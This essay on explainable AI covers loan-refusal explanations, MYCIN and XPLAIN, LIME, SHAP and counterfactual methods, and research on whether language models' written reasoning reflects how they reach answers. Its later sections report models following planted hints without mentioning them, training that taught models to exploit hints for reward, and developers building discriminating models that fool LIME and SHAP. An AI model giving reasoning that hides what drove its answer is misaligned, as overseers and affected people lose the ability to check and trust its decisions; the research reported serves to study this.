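# Can AI systems justify their decisions, and can people check the justification?

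## What does it mean for a system to justify a decision?

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to explain to people how an AI system arrived at its output. The work goes back to the 1970s, but the name became common only after DARPA, the US defence research agency, called for proposals on it in 2016. Banks, hospitals and public offices use software to score and classify people. Those who act on the scores and those affected by them may want to know how the system produced an output, or whether the output is right. An answer to one of these questions may not answer the other.

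### A refused loan

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of a lender whose software estimates how likely each applicant is to default. The software uses facts such as income, employment, existing debt and credit history to produce a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a greater risk. The lender rejects any applicant whose score is above a threshold it has set. One applicant has a low income, a stable job and two recent defaults. Her score is 0.8, which is above the threshold, so the lender rejects her, and she asks why.

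The lender could show her a trace, which is a record of the steps, inputs or sources that produced the output. In her case, the trace would include the figures used in the calculation, the score and the threshold. The lender could instead give her an explanation, which is an account of why the system produced this output. It might say that the defaults raised her score most, the low income raised it further, and the stable job lowered it a little. Feature attribution, a family of methods that assign each input a contribution to the output, produces explanations of this sort. Or the lender could offer a justification, which consists of reasons to think the refusal was right. These might be that people with records like hers have often failed to repay, that the lender's data about her are accurate, and that a responsible lender may set such a threshold. These reasons don't describe the calculation,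 and someone who had never seen the software could give them. The applicant could accept the whole explanation and still think the refusal was wrong.

US credit law requires lenders to give refused applicants a limited explanation, but not a justification. A lender must state specific reasons for the refusal. According to the 1976 legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, people who were previously told only that they had not met the lender's standards should benefit from learning that the problem was, for example, a recent change of job. Under the official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9* from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, the stated reasons should accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor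 adversely affected an applicant". It may write "length of residence" without further explanation. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a debt.

Writers disagree about what a justification has to achieve. For Tajouri and colleagues, it gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable to the people who receive it. Muralidharan and Savulescu ask for "algorithmic justifiability", an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. A justification can meet one standard and fail the other, since people sometimes accept bad reasons and reject good ones. Someone who wants to check a decision needs reasons that bear on its correctness, even if they don't lead her to accept it. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI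 Systems to Decision Subjects* that to contest a decision, a person needs to see its rationale as well as have a transparent system.

### MYCIN, and the reasons missing from its rules

Researchers faced this problem long before lenders used neural networks. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. It was an expert system, which means its knowledge took the form of if-then rules drawn from human specialists. Most of the rules included a number for the strength of the evidence. MYCIN's designers thought physicians would accept a program's advice only if the program could account for it, so they built in two commands, WHY and HOW.

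*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a sample session with the program MYCIN. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program responds with the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established the organism's staining result, rod shape and response to oxygen. Under this rule, if the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale) that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN gives the higher-level goal that this conclusion would serve, which is identifying the organism. HOW traces a conclusion back to its basis. When the physician asks how MYCIN established the response to oxygen, it names the rule it used. For the staining result, it prints "You said so" and the number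 of the question she had answered.

MYCIN produced these replies from its history tree, a record it kept as it ran. Each node represented a goal and stored the rules MYCIN had tried for it, whether each had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed. The replies are hard to fault as reports of what the program did.

William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, built a tutoring program called GUIDON to teach MYCIN's rules to medical students, and was surprised by how little the system's explanations could help a student. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981; published as a journal article in 1983) traces the failure to how MYCIN handled the question WHY. The program responded with the rule that needed the piece of information and what that rule would conclude. It could not explain why the rule was true.

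Clancey's best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. The drug settles in growing bone and can permanently blacken a child's teeth, and people do not want black teeth. The rule includes none of these reasons. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that he knew what all the words in the rule meant but still could not see why it was correct. Wallis and Shortliffe describe another MYCIN rule, for pairing two antibiotics, which left out the fact that the drugs work better together against certain serious infections. The rules omitted such things for efficiency, since the program could reach the right prescription without them.

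Medical reasons could not fill some of the gaps in MYCIN's explanations. The system tried the rules relevant to a question in numerical order, so it sometimes considered one hypothesis before another only because of how the rules were numbered.

Clancey also saw that adding reasons has no obvious end. One can expand the tetracycline rule into a chain from the drug to the bones to the teeth, and continue to the theory of chemical bonds. People stop asking when the explanation reaches something they already accept. That point depends on what they know, and the explanation need not be true. Teachers long told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research had discredited this explanation by the time Clancey wrote, but the sign was still useful and students still found the explanation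 satisfying.

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, made the same complaint about a different program and proposed a remedy. The program, the Digitalis Advisor, helped physicians set doses of a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. If a physician typed "why?" when prompted for the patient's calcium level, the program responded that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This was accurate but gave a physician very little information. Swartout compared such a program to a cook who follows a recipe and bakes a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer had known why calcium mattered but left that knowledge out because the program could run without it.

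One could attach prewritten text to each part of a program, but Swartout objected that people can change the text or the code without changing the other, so the two may stop matching. XPLAIN instead used a second program, the program writer, to write the dosing program and record how it did so. The program writer drew on a domain model, which held facts about causes, and on domain principles, which held general methods. One fact was that high calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its rhythm, which can lead to a fatal disturbance. One method was to reduce the dose of a drug if the patient shows a finding that, combined with a larger amount of the drug, leads to something dangerous. The program writer searched the facts for such findings and found two, high calcium and low potassium. It then wrote a dosing step for each and filed the step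 under the goal it served.

When a physician asked the new version why it needed the potassium level, it could look up this record and explain that it lowers the dose when potassium is low because low potassium and digitalis disturb the heart's rhythm in the same way.

XPLAIN could give medical reasons for its dosing steps, which MYCIN could not do by replaying its rules. Because XPLAIN's dosing program and its justification came from the same source, the two always matched, but both could be wrong. If a person had entered a false causal claim, XPLAIN would have generated a bad dosing step and a fluent medical reason for it. By 1993 Clancey had given up the idea that the reasons behind a rule are objective documentation of its correctness. He had come to see them as design rationales, a record of why people built the system as they did, and he thought people could rationalize for or against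 a rule in any number of ways as circumstances changed.

### Systems without written rules

Most AI systems in use today are trained models, programs whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules that someone wrote and can explain. Developers choose a general form of calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the outputs fit the examples, such as records of past borrowers. Some trained models are small enough to read, such as a credit score that adds up three weighted inputs.

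A neural network is a trained model that passes its inputs through layers of simple arithmetic units. It may have from a few hundred to many billions of parameters, and in general no single parameter stands for a rule that a person could read. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It is usually trained further to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

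Swartout's remedy does not carry over easily to neural networks. He could record the reasons behind each step of the dosing program because those reasons were facts and methods that people had written down. A complete log of a neural network's training would contain billions of small numerical changes, each made because it reduced the error on some examples. Comparing a chain of thought to MYCIN's answer to WHY is also misleading, though the two can look much alike. MYCIN printed rules that it had applied, whereas a chain of thought is more text from the model, and researchers have to find out by experiment whether it matches the computation behind the answer.

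### Faithfulness, plausibility and verifiability

People could mostly assume that a rule-based program's explanation matched the program, but they can't assume this with trained models. The standard terms for discussing the problem come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to the person reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that researchers measure the two separately, and that people's opinions of an explanation cannot serve as evidence of its faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge that would not have needed the explanation.

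How, then, could one test for it? Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the tests that researchers were using:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model treats similar inputs alike if and only if its reasoning about them is similar, so the explanations for two nearly identical applicants with the same result ought to agree.
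- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. If the defaults really drove the refusal, deleting them should change the result.

None of these assumptions is safe. Two models could reach the same answers by different routes, and inputs often matter in combination. Jacovi and Goldberg do not necessarily endorse the assumption of independence. They also expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation is simpler than the process it describes and so loses information. They advise asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful or not.

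Verifiability, a different property, is the degree to which an explanation lets a person tell a correct output from an incorrect one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they are verifiable, and uses a maze as an example. A program reports that there is a way through the maze and highlights a path. Anyone can trace the path to see whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. This check works equally well whether the program tried every dead end first or copied the path from somebody else. If the path runs into a wall, however, the check proves only that this path fails, and there may be another.

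The maze path can be checked even though it doesn't describe how the answer was found. The car's age is the opposite case. A lender that gives it as the reason for a refusal may be giving a faithful account of the decision, even if the decision was bad. But the account won't convince the applicant or help them work out whether the refusal was sound.

A convincing false account can do more harm than either. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she was refused because of her low income, when her score actually depended on her postcode. Lenders have good reason to consider income, so she believes the explanation, spends a year earning more, and is refused again. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation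 may be the worst case there. Developers can easily produce such explanations by accident, because a system trained to imitate explanations written by people will learn to sound right, but nothing in that training ties its text to the model's decision.

An explanation can help people catch a model's errors without giving them any true information about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a hypothetical system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, even though every highlight would be a false claim about what had influenced the model.

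The loan fits these categories less neatly than the maze does, because the applicant can't verify the decision by tracing a path. She can check that the defaults are hers and that the score was over the threshold. But a score of 0.8 is a forecast, and once the lender has refused her, nobody can find out whether she would have repaid this loan. Fok and Weld accept that some problems may have no verifiable answer. For decisions like this one, people can check only parts of the case, such as the data, the arithmetic, the lender's record on similar applicants and the fairness of the policy.

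### Who does the checking

Which of those parts a person can check depends on her access to the system. A developer with full access can inspect the parameters and training data, read the logs, and rerun the application without the defaults to see whether the score falls. She is therefore best placed to test whether an explanation is faithful, but her access gives her no special insight into whether two defaults justify denying someone a loan.

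A domain expert, in this case an experienced credit officer, can judge whether the stated reasons support the decision. The officer sees the application, the score and any explanation, and can often supply reasons that the explanation leaves out, just as a specialist reading MYCIN's rule about the two antibiotics would already have known why they go together. But the officer usually cannot inspect the model, and so has to trust that the stated reasons were the ones that produced the decision.

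The affected person typically has only the letter. She is also usually a non-expert, in the sense that she could not reliably estimate default risks across thousands of borrowers without the system. Tajouri and colleagues observe that explanations for technical readers are meant to help debug and validate a system, while those for lay readers are meant to justify decisions or build trust, and an account can build trust without being faithful. But the applicant has evidence that the developer and the credit officer lack. If one of the two defaults belongs to somebody else with the same name, she is likely to be the first to notice, provided that the letter mentions the defaults.

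## How is a score or classification traced back to its inputs?

In a letter refusing a loan, a lender can name only the inputs it has traced to the applicant's score. This is easy with some models because anyone can redo the calculation by hand. For other models, developers run a second program that tests the model from the outside, either to estimate how much each input contributed or to find a change that would have reversed the decision.

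### Models that people can read

When a model is a points table, a score can be traced to its inputs by reading the table. One table for estimating whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years has five lines. A person gets one point for two or more prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or over. The other two lines add points for other facts about the arrest record. A total of 1 means a risk of 50%, and a total of 2 means 73.1%. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and no points from the other lines can see which facts gave him his two points, and that his estimate would have been 50% if he had been 25.

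A rule list works in a similar way. One with three rules predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. These rules look like something an expert might have written for MYCIN, but an algorithm chose them from data. It searched for the list with the lowest value of

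error rate + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy that the developer will give up to make the list one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by cutting the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Both examples come from Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use such models instead of explaining opaque ones. Part of its argument is that a separate explanation may not be faithful to the opaque model. If the explanation matched the model completely, it could replace it. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for a tenth of the people, who can't tell that theirs is wrong.

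An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while using different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Their formula depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, and that its scores may be related to race only through age and criminal history.

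COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of the questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. A defendant could check the facts used by the three-rule list in a minute.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) states the usual objection to readable models, which is that complex models such as deep neural networks often achieve higher accuracy. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth for tables of data with meaningful columns. The three-rule list predicted about as well as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it, but readable models did just as well as the opaque ones.

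Krishna and colleagues report accuracies for their models that fit Rudin's claim better than their own. On a standard set of 1,000 German loan applicants, logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, was right 74% of the time. A neural network was right 70% of the time, and two methods that combine many decision trees were right 75% and 69% of the time. The test covered only 200 applicants, so the order could easily change, but there is no sign that the complex models were more accurate.

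Rudin's explanation is that limited data usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large enough collection of these probably includes a readable one. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one. Rudin reports never having met a high-stakes problem that required an opaque model, but this doesn't show that there are none. She also grants that deep learning brings major gains on images, that finding a short, accurate model is computationally hard, and that companies profit from keeping models secret.

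Another objection is that a readable form doesn't help if the model is too long for anyone to read, such as a rule list with 200 conditions. Rudin answers that a long model can still provide short reasons. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred rules, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts". The applicant needs to see only one rule that she meets, which is a true and sufficient reason for the refusal. However, if she meets two rules and the lender tells her about only one, she can fix that problem and still be refused under the other. Experiments with users have also found that readable models do not always help people catch mistakes.

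### LIME and SHAP

The two best-known attribution methods for models that nobody can read are LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, and SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. Both can work without seeing a model's parameters, by submitting inputs and recording outputs. LIME explains one applicant's score in four steps:

1. The program makes many altered copies of her record, for instance by adding random amounts to her income and debt.
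2. It submits each copy to the model and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to her real record.
4. It fits a simple linear formula to the weighted scores, using few inputs. The coefficients of this formula are the explanation.

In the notation of Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, f is the model, g is the linear formula, π(x′) is the weight of an altered copy x′, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many inputs. LIME chooses the g that minimises

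Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

A LIME coefficient is therefore a local slope, roughly how fast the score changes with that input among people similar to her. Whoever sets the weights decides what counts as similar. Because the copies are random, a second run can also give somewhat different coefficients.

SHAP asks how much of the gap between her prediction and a baseline belongs to each input. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the inputs are the team, and v(S) is the model's prediction when only the inputs in the set S are known. With p inputs in total, the share of input i is

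φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when i joins the set. The first is the fraction of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. In other words, SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes.

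Take a model that predicts the chance of approval from two inputs, income and debt. For one applicant it predicts 0.5 when neither is known, 0.4 with only her income, 0.3 with only her debt, and 0.1 with both. There are two orders in which to reveal them:

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| Debt, then income | 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
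| Average | −0.15 | −0.25 |

The two averages add up to −0.4, which is the whole drop from 0.5 to 0.1.

The applicant learns that her debt lowered the prediction more than her income did. She doesn't learn how much debt to pay off, since −0.25 is not a rate per pound. Without the debt figure, the prediction would rise from 0.1 to 0.4, which is a rise of 0.3 rather than 0.25. This is because the two inputs together lower the prediction by 0.1 more than the sum of their separate effects. SHAP splits that extra 0.1 equally between them, so neither number reveals it. The table also doesn't help decide whether a lender should refuse someone with her debts.

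SHAP's main attraction is that Lundberg and Lee proved only Shapley values meet three conditions at once: the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, a missing input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model increases its contribution or leaves it the same. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes as given v, the function that defines what the model predicts when only some inputs are known. Somebody has to choose that function, and the choice affects the shares.

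When an input is left out to measure its effect, software usually substitutes values from other people's records and averages the results, so the contribution assigned to the input depends on whose records are used. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the formula for a linear model, in which an input's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. Suppose each extra £10,000 of income adds 0.05 to the chance of approval, and an applicant earns £20,000 less than the average applicant. The SHAP value of her income is −0.10. If the lender compares her only with people who earn about what she does, the value is about zero, even though the model and her record are the same.

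Another choice is whether to draw the missing values from everyone or only from people who resemble her on the known inputs. Drawing from everyone creates combinations of inputs that no real person has. Drawing from similar people can give a share to an input the model never uses, because that input is correlated with one the model does use.

The calculation also takes a lot of computing. With p inputs there are 2ᵖ sets to evaluate, which is over a million for the 20 inputs in the German loan data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is intractable in general, so for larger models the software uses a sample of the sets.

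Lenders then have to shorten the result to fit a letter, which can leave out much of it. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a credit-risk study with 17 inputs, the top five inputs accounted for 67.4% of the total SHAP attribution, and it took eight to reach 80%. A letter based on the top four would leave out at least about a third of the total.

### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected loan applicant may care less about how much each input contributed to her score than about what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving one with every automated decision, partly because EU data protection law offered little else. In the paper's example, an applicant with an income of £30,000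 would have been offered the loan if her income had been £45,000.

To find such a statement, a program changes some inputs in the applicant's record x, runs the model on each altered version, and keeps the record x′ that is closest to x among those the model would approve. Anyone with access to the model can check the statement by submitting x′, but they can't check a SHAP value this way.

The "closest" change is hard to define because a program needs some way to compare, say, £5,000 less debt with one more year in the same job, and the data don't provide one. Different measures of distance give different answers, all of them true of the model. In one of Rudin's examples, an applicant could qualify by cutting her debt by $5,000 and increasing her savings by 50%, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. Which is easier depends on her circumstances, which the lender knows little about,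 and she may find out only by trying. Wachter and colleagues accept that there are several valid answers, and suggest giving people a varied set instead of the single nearest one.

Some changes are impossible to make. If the nearest approved record has no defaults, the explanation is accurate, but the applicant can't act on it unless one of the defaults on her record isn't hers. Nor can she act on "if you had been ten years older". A program can hold such inputs fixed, but someone has to specify which ones.

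Other changes affect more than one variable, but the definition in Wachter and colleagues holds every other variable constant. For example, a person who changes jobs to earn £45,000 also resets her length of employment, and the model may refuse her for that. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating such changes together so that the result describes a realistic situation.

A counterfactual can also be a faithful account of foolish reasoning. Wachter and colleagues mention someone who trusts people more if they are Capricorns.

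### Methods that disagree about the same case

Two attribution methods can give different reasons for the same model decision. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

They then measured this disagreement by training models on four datasets and comparing six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP), and four gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in an input. For each pair of methods they calculated, among other things, how many of the top inputs matched and whether these were in the same order. With a neural network trained on seven facts about each defendant in the COMPAS data, the two methods ranked the inputs in partly reversed order for some defendants in 10 of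 the 15 pairs. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German loan data, which have more inputs. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. The exception was images divided into large regions, where LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

Another 25 people, from universities and companies, looked at pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network and chose which to rely on when the two explanations disagreed. Many preferred a method because of its theory, because it was published recently, or because its explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is worrying because it favors plausible explanations, which may not be faithful to the network. Of the 14 people who had met disagreements in their own work, seven used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve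 them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

The recent paper *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* found milder disagreement on credit data, though it compared overall rankings and not explanations for single applicants. LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten inputs, but the similarity in how they ordered those eight was weak enough that it could be due to chance. LIME's top input, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

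SHAP and LIME sometimes disagree because they measure different things, even when both are correct. In a linear model, an applicant with an exactly average income gets a SHAP value of zero for income, because SHAP measures how far that income moves the score from the average. LIME reports a positive slope, because it measures how the score changes as income changes. Random variation may also explain some of the disagreement. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared the two methods after grouping ages into bands and found that LIME's results for the same person varied between runs 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. The experiment could not separate the effect of this variation from that of the difference in definition.

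One response is to trust explanations more when methods agree. *XALIGN* (2026) found that methods agreed on the German data about loan duration, credit amount and checking-account status. It treats this as evidence that the pattern isn't an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that the pattern is correct or causal. That seems reasonable as long as the methods can fail independently. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that different methods' explanations agree. Because the developer has built in that agreement, it is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are faithful.

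*The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 preprint, argues that when inputs are correlated, no method can rank all of them by importance in a way that is both faithful to each model and the same across equally accurate models. Suppose income and rent rise and fall together. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and the next an equally accurate model that relies mainly on rent. A ranking that stays the same for both models is wrong about at least one of them, unless it leaves the two inputs unranked. Rudin welcomes this abundance of good models because it lets experts choose a readable one. The preprint proposes averaging the attributions over many trained models. This gives a more stable result, but the average may not describe the particular model that refused the applicant.

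### Hidden bias and the limits of attribution

A developer can also mislead deliberately. Slack and colleagues showed that a model can be built to discriminate by race or sex against real people while LIME and SHAP attribute its decisions mostly to harmless inputs. Both methods query the model with artificial records that often look unlike real ones, so the model can treat the two differently. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. A regulator shouldn't clear a model based on its attributions alone, and can compare its decisions on real applicants from different groups, where the discrimination still shows.

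Even when attributions are correctly computed and the model was not designed to mislead, they can fail to tell people what they want to know. Someone may want to know how the output would respond if one input changed a little, for example whether a slightly higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for many models, no way of reading SHAP values can be guaranteed to answer this better than guessing.

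The proof covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the same attribution it would get from its own effect alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, one of the gradient methods that Krishna and colleagues tested.

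An example with a single input shows why the result holds. Suppose models A and B both predict a 0.1 chance of approval at the applicant's income, and both average 0.5 over other applicants. Completeness then requires the attribution for income to be −0.4 in both models. But near her income, A's prediction may rise with income while B's falls, so she can't tell from the attribution whether earning slightly more would help or hurt her chances. The theorem shows that for any two behaviours one wants to tell apart, there are models with those behaviours and identical attributions. It applies to classes of models flexible enough to include such pairs, such as ordinary neural networks, but not to linear models.

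This is a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data (including credit approvals) and three of images. They used the attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the simpler gradient methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

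The proposed fix is to test the model directly. To learn whether a higher income would help, a lender can change the income, leave every other input alone, and run the model again, as in a search for a counterfactual. By one calculation, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% reliability and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in ten inputs moves the output by more than 1%, provided the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. A lender can do this for a handful of inputs, but an applicant who has only the lender's letter can't run the model.

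## Does the reasoning a language model writes show how it reached its answer?

A lender has to run LIME, SHAP or a search for counterfactuals to explain a credit model's score, but many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that assesses loan applications might write several paragraphs about an applicant's income and defaults and then recommend refusal. Each word the model writes depends on all the text before it, so this reasoning, called a chain of thought, can change the answer. But the answer can also depend directly on the question. If a loan officer has typed "I'd refuse this one" into the file, that remark could lead to the refusal while the reasoning discusses only the defaults.

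### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested for this kind of omission in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave prompts features that favoured a particular answer, for instance by making option A the right answer to every worked example. The models' answers moved towards the favoured option, while their reasoning offered other grounds. Researchers now call this a cue test. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a recent version in four steps:

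1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without any hint.
2. It answers the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, the experimenter counts the hint as having influenced it, and drops all other cases.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. The share of cases in which it does is the faithfulness rate.

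Young took the design from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). In that paper, Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They reported that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

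Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose developers publish the parameters, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. With the five kinds that added text to the prompt, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases, almost double the rate Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that the newer hints may have been blunter, the model may have changed, or the judge may have been more generous in deciding what counted as acknowledging the hint.

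The choice of judge matters a great deal. Young scored the same cases in two ways. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other procedure searched for keywords such as "professor", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The two methods put the hints in different orders:

| Hint | Acknowledged, by single judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
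|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automated grader expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A model might mention the professor, seem to set his view aside, and then give other grounds for his answer. That reasoning would pass the keyword search but could fail with the judge, which may be why the professor hint has the highest rate on the keyword search and the second lowest with the judge.

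Some of the switches may also be accidental, since any change to a prompt can change a model's answer when it was close to choosing another. The sixth hint, which only reordered the options, produced 186 switches. A similar number of accidental switches would hardly affect the result for the stolen answer key, which had 3,232 switches, but could account for a sizeable part of the 650 that followed the claim about an earlier conversation.

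People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for keywords meant to detect mentions of the hint. Of the cases where a model followed a hint, 55.4% had a keyword only in the reasoning, 32.4% in both texts, 11.8% in neither and 0.5% only in the answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed hints 819 times, and none of its answers contained a keyword. The true gap may be smaller, because keywords such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation" can easily turn up by chance in reasoning that runs to thousands of words. But chance matches can't explain why the answers so rarely mention the hints.

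Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that cue tests work only on models whose answers are swayed by cues. As models improve, they follow hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. That hasn't yet happened with open-weight models, since the 12 in Young's study switched answers in between 20.2% and 44.6% of hinted runs. But a cue test can detect only the influences an experimenter planted, and most real prompts have no planted hint.

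### Tampering with the reasoning

Another way to test reasoning is to change it and see whether the answer changes too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) made four kinds of change to the reasoning of Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. If the answer stayed the same, the model had not needed the missing part. They inserted a mistake into one step to see whether it carried through to the answer. They paraphrased the reasoning to check whether its exact wording held information that a reader would miss. They also replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of similar length to check whether the model benefited only from having more text to compute over.

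Filler did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, so the model's answers depended at least partly on the content of the reasoning. They depended on it heavily in some tasks, but in others the model gave nearly the same answers however the experimenters changed the reasoning.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, applied the first of these tests to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They stopped the reasoning at many points and forced an answer. They also gave the text so far to a second language model and asked which answer, if any, the text had reached. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions that mostly require recall, the forced answers matched the final ones long before the second model could find an answer in the text. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the forced answers and the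 second model's answers improved at more similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the two rates, where zero means they were equal, was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B it was 0.334 and 0.185, so even on hard questions its text lagged behind its answers.

One of the easy questions asked what "New World Order" meant. DeepSeek-R1's confidence in option B was above 90% before the reasoning began, according to measurements from inside the network. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, by contrast, it first favoured the answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38 it wrote about the difference between the versions, and the internal measurement changed at about the same time.

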